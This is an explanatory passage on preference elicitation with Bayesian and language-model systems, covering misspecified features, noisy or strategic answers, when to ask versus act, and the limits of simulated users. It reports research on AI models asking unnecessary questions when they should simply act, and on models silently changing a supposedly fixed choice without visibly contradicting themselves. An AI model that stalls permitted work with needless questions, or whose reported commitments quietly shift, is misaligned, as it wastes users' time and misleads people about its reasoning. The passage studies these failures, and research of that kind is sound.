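A Bayesian program can update correctly on every answer and still reach the wrong conclusion, because it compares only the hypotheses its builder gave it. A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the process that produced the data. In preference elicitation, a common cause is a missing feature.

### A traveller whose reason is not on the list

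Suppose a traveller cares only about being home by dinner, but the program's features are still price and journey time. The traveller chooses repeatedly between the cheap flight and the fast flight from the first example. In each choice, exactly one of the two flights lands in time for dinner, and four times out of five it is the fast one. The program starts with equal probabilities for its three kinds of traveller.

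| Choices observed | Fast flight chosen | Probability of "time-minded" | Predicted chance of picking a fast flight that lands too late | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.999 | 0.86 | 0 |

Each new batch of choices raises the program's confidence but worsens its prediction for late flights. This is normal when Bayes' rule is applied to a wrong model. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* explains that, under fairly broad conditions, the posterior settles on the available hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) found that the posterior can fail to do even this in simple regression problems. A probability of 0.999 therefore means only that "time-minded" fits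 much better than the two alternatives.

Choosing questions by EIG can worsen the errors caused by a wrong model. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles. When the program assumed the right theory of choice, it learned faster from questions chosen by EIG than from random ones. When the simulated people followed a different theory, the EIG questions led to worse predictions than random ones, because they concentrated on gambles that seemed informative under the wrong theory. Sloman and colleagues suggest either adding some exploratory questions or assuming that choices are noisier. Assuming more noise reduced the bias, but it also limits what the program can learn from each answer.

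Irrelevant features cause the opposite error. If early flights happen to be on blue aeroplanes, a program with a feature for colour may wrongly infer that the user prefers blue. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a language model judge several times whether each feature matters for the task. The more confident the model is that a feature is irrelevant, the more tightly the program constrains that feature's weight.

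### Surprise under every hypothesis

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the overall probability of the evidence. Most programs discard it after rescaling, but it is the most direct warning sign available that the model is wrong. Suppose one flight is both cheaper and faster than another, with scores of (0.9, 0.9) against (0.3, 0.3). All three kinds of traveller have a 4.7% chance of choosing the worse flight. If a traveller chooses it three times in a row because only that flight lands before dinner, the probability of those choices is about one in 9,400 under every hypothesis. The posterior doesn't move, since the three likelihoods are equal, but recording the denominator would reveal the problem.

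Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this kind of check into a robot arm. In their example, a person keeps pushing the arm down because cups should stay near the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. The program infers $\beta$, the reliability of the person's choices, together with the preferences $\theta$:

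$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \beta)\,b(\theta, \beta)$$

Here $u$ is the person's input, $b$ is the old belief and $b'$ is the new one. If no $\theta$ explains the input, probability moves to low values of $\beta$, and the program learns less from each correction. In the flight example, the three odd choices would favour $\beta = 0$ (random choice) over $\beta = 5$ by about 1,200 to 1.

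Bobu and colleagues point out that a missing preference can look like slight noise, as it does in the table above. A traveller who cares mainly about time should choose the cheap flight about 6 times in 40, and this one did so 8 times, a difference small enough to be noise. But in all eight cases the fast flight landed too late, which suggests a missing preference about arrival time. A language model could look for such a pattern in the full flight descriptions and propose a new feature, much as GUIDE proposes new dimensions from remarks that fit none of its existing ones.

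A low score is harder to interpret when the evidence is a sentence, because the sentence's length or wording can also lower the score. It may work better to ask the model directly whether the sentence mentions anything the features leave out.

### How well a weighted sum predicts people

A model can also be wrong because it combines the right features in the wrong way. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested a weighted sum on the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. Their 26 respondents, recruited through academic communities, chose between two possible results of an allocation policy or answered "too close to call". Each option listed six outcomes, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and the distance hearts travel.

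The program, which is not Bayesian, keeps the set of weights that fit the answers so far and asks questions that shrink the set. It needed an average of 39.8 questions per respondent, with a range of 17 to 74. Each respondent then answered ten random validation questions. The fitted weights matched 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% after Zilberstein and colleagues removed the 12 "too close to call" replies.

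They also counted an answer as a match if the weights favoured the other option by no more than 0.1, which raised the figure to 91.2%. Either answer counts as correct on a close pair, so this figure isn't accuracy in the usual sense. It does show that nearly two-thirds of the mismatches were on pairs the model scored as close, where noisy answers are most likely.

Thirteen respondents had also explained some of their choices in writing. For them, the weights alone matched 82.3% of validation answers. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models their earlier answers and explanations, and had the models predict the validation answers.

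| Language model | Answers and explanations | Fitted weights as well | Fitted weights decide unless the pair is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The weights beat the best language-model version by only four of 130 validation answers, far too few to show that the weights are better. The gap of 9 to 18 points between the weights and models without them is more convincing. These results support using linear weights as a default and suggest that a written explanation does not easily replace them. The comparison did not include the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

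The study provides much less evidence about missing features. Respondents saw six numbers for each option, and the program had the same six, so nothing outside the list could affect the choice. Someone comparing real flights also sees the airline, airport and departure time. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the 24% mismatch rate could come from preferences that a weighted sum can't express or from people's inconsistency.

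Zilberstein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for restricting the form of the utility function. If more of every outcome is better but utility can otherwise take any form, the information needed to find the best outcome for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. A more flexible model therefore needs extra information, such as a prior or the person's own explanations.

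### Letting people correct the inferences

*From Weights to Words* partly fixes the problem of wrong features. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas, or emotional depth and humour for films. The program finds a direction for each dimension in the 4,096-number vectors that represent the options, and learns preferences only along those ten directions.

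In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. Compared with ten random directions, the named dimensions improved predictions of left-out choices by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation between options. A language model's ideas about why people make their choices are therefore useful even if nobody edits them.

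Other participants saw three inferences after each choice, for example that they like emotional films. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale. The table shows how much these edits improved results over using the named dimensions alone.

| Kind of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
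| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Edits helped most when the program had seen few choices. The gains depend on weighting the edits correctly. The researchers worked out the right weight from the data afterwards, and a new subject would need its own pilot study.

In every condition, including the one where the edits didn't improve accuracy, people preferred the summaries that used their edits. A user's approval of a preference profile is therefore not evidence that the profile predicts well.

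The repair is also incomplete, because participants could change a sentence but could not add an eleventh dimension. The traveller in the example could delete "you like short journeys", which would make the program less confident about booking the late flight. But the program would still need to learn about dinner to book the right one.

### Answers that are inconsistent, uncertain or strategic

Even with the right features, people's answers vary with how a program asks. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked with four AI models and then judged them in several ways. Participants' numerical ratings and their rankings, collected minutes apart, agreed on the favourite model only 68.8% of the time. What people said they would pay agreed with their ratings 72.3% of the time. Behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first, matched stated preferences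 in about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. General preferences were much steadier, with 92% of the same participants agreeing with what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave.

The Bradley–Terry formula treats mistakes between very different options as almost impossible, but people sometimes misread questions or click the wrong button. A builder can add a small chance $\varepsilon$ that the answer is random:

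$$P'(a \text{ over } b \mid w) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(a \text{ over } b \mid w) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so no single answer can favour one hypothesis over another by more than 19 to 1. The program therefore needs more questions, but asking them can be worthwhile. In Zilberstein and colleagues' simulations, a method that needed about as few questions as theirs lost the most accuracy when answers became noisy.

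A noise term works for random errors but does little about errors that all favour the same answer. Mentioning $150 may make that sum seem a normal price for saving three hours, making every kind of traveller more likely to say "yes". Repeating the question would repeat the bias and count it again. Asking about the same trade-off in another form, such as how large a discount would make the slower flight acceptable, at least gives the program a chance to detect the bias.

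Allowing "I don't know" stops people from inventing an answer, but the program needs a likelihood for that reply too. Suppose it assumes the balanced traveller gives this reply 40% of the time and the other two give it 10% of the time each. Starting from equal probabilities, one "I don't know" raises the probability of "balanced" to 0.67. That is reasonable if the traveller finds the options equally good. If the traveller has never heard of the airport, the reply is no evidence about how they weigh price and time, and the posterior should not change. A follow-up question, "Are they equally good, or is it hard to judge?", would separate these cases.

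Some people have a reason to mislead the program. To get a better flight, an employee whose company is paying may exaggerate the importance of arriving early. A hospital that expects a survey to affect where hearts go may overstate the importance of outcomes that favour its patients. Zilberstein and colleagues cite a position paper by members of their group arguing that heart allocation policy should account for incentives. Noise terms can't correct for exaggeration, because someone who exaggerates carefully gives consistent answers. The likelihood would have to include what the person gains from each answer, but the elicitation systems covered here generally assume that people answer sincerely.

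### When uncertainty does not matter

A program doesn't have to resolve every doubt. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, define when it should. Let $\Gamma(p)$ be the set of acceptable options under preferences $p$, and take all the preferences that fit what the person has said:

$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_{p} \Gamma(p)$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains an option, the program should act. If each set contains an option but no option is in all of them, it should ask. If no option meets the person's firm requirements, it should propose relaxing one of those requirements. For example, if the person requires a direct flight under $100 and none exists, asking about preference weights will not help.

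In the simplified pair of flights used to explain value of information, once the program has ruled out the price-minded traveller, it can book the fast flight because both remaining kinds of traveller would accept it. But while the price-minded traveller has any probability at all, this rule requires the program to ask a question. A value-of-information calculation would account for that probability being only 0.056 and might favour booking immediately. The rule therefore suits decisions where a rare mistake is unacceptable, but leads to too many questions in other cases.

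Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 puzzles about meetings, apartments, shared objects and matching, and used exact solvers to find the correct decisions. GPT-6 Astra was right 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came on puzzles where it should have acted. It erred on 14% of the puzzles where acting was justified and on under 1% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on puzzles where it should have acted.

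Part of this came from the prompt. In a second comparison on half of the puzzles, Li and colleagues specified what each type of answer had to contain, and Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. Asking for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised it to 97.6%. The puzzles are also much tidier than conversations, since each has at most one thing unresolved. Still, the task suits a hybrid system well, because a program with particles can check without a language model whether the same flight is acceptable under every particle with more than negligible probability.

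### Simulated users

Much of the evidence about hybrid elicitation comes from simulated users, including the main results for APRICOT, PEBOL, BED-LLM, LILO, CAPE and GUIDE. Experimenters can run and repeat simulations easily, and they can calculate regret because they know the true preferences. But simulated users are often built on the same assumptions as the system under test. GUIDE's simulated investors, for example, had utilities of exactly the form GUIDE assumes. A test with such users can't reveal the dinner problem.

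*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses three agents: a user with hidden preferences, an assistant that has to discover them, and a judge. If related language models fill all three roles, they may encode the same assumptions about how a person with a given taste talks. A likelihood from one model will then fit another's simulated answers better than a real person's.

PRISM-X compared simulated users with real ones by having GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's profile. Across the whole sample, the simulated users came close to people's overall ranking of the four models, but they did poorly at matching individuals. The simulator picked a participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading that person's actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time after holding its own. Guessing would score 25%, and the 68.8% agreement between people's own ratings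 and rankings is a reasonable ceiling. Simulation may therefore be good enough to compare systems on average, but testing preference elicitation requires simulated users that match individuals.

Simulated people are also easier to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start, behaved more uniformly and objected less when something went wrong. An elicitation system will therefore look more efficient with simulated users than with real ones. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made AI agents look too successful on moderately difficult tasks and not successful enough on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the results would not correct the bias.

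One experiment suggests that testing on simulated users instead of people can change a study's conclusion. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two methods that infer a person's writing preferences from edits. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat a version without personalisation after one edit. With 30 people, one method showed no significant improvement over ten rounds. The other did improve, but the eight people who used it seemed to be just deleting sentences, so the researchers hesitated to credit the method. The groups were small and the model is old, and the researchers present the study as a caution about simulated users rather than a general conclusion about them.

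A simulated user may also lack stable preferences. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten targets and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which target the model had chosen. The target changed at least once in 94% to 100% of games for the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of these models still never openly contradicted themselves, so someone reading the transcript would not have noticed the change.

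Writing the hidden preferences into the prompt prevents this, and most elicitation experiments do so. But a description such as "a retired investor who dislikes risk" leaves many preferences unspecified. When a question concerns one of them, the model has to make up an answer, and may make up a different one later. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related fault in models' estimates of what a person would pay. The difference between the prices for two items should equal the payment that makes the person willing to swap them. The models' estimates departed from this so far that no single utility function could represent them faithfully, and regret measured against a simulated user with such inconsistent preferences has no clear meaning.

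Simulated users can be made more realistic. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) simulated readers of science news. A plainly prompted model answered comprehension questions too accurately and never answered "I don't know". Its answers came much closer to those of real readers when it could give that answer and when the program sampled from probabilities the model had stated. But tuning the simulator required answers from 30 students, and even then it overestimated what readers knew before reading. Simulated users for preference elicitation would need similar data from people.

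### What a fair test with people would measure

A fair test would involve people with their own preferences and have them decide something that affects them, such as which film they will watch. Every system should use the same language model and get the same amount of the person's time. The comparison should include a current model with a good prompt, the explicit system with random questions, and a recommendation based on the average person with no questions at all. In CAPE's experiments, that last baseline beat a trained questioning policy.

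Tests should mainly measure how well each system predicts the person's later choices from full descriptions, which include details outside the feature list. Log-loss or the Brier score would measure how accurate the predicted probabilities are. Repeating some of the choices would show how consistently people choose, and so how much of the remaining error a better system could remove. Testers should also record how satisfied people are with the chosen item after using it, since approval of a summary can be misleading.

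The burden on people matters as much as accuracy. Zilberstein and colleagues excluded respondents who quit, on average after 8.3 questions, but a system that makes people quit has failed them. Testers should report how many people quit, how long the process took, how often people answered "I don't know" and what the results were for people with unusual tastes.

Such a study needs more participants than most earlier studies had. In the heart study, the standard deviation of accuracy between people was 16 points. With that much variation and ten test choices per person, a study needs about 170 people per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two systems. OPEN's study had between 39 and 48. PRISM-X shows that a larger study is feasible. Each of its participants tried all the models without knowing which was which, and using this design would reduce the number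 of people needed. Running matched simulated users alongside, as PRISM-X did, would also show which existing results from simulated users to believe.
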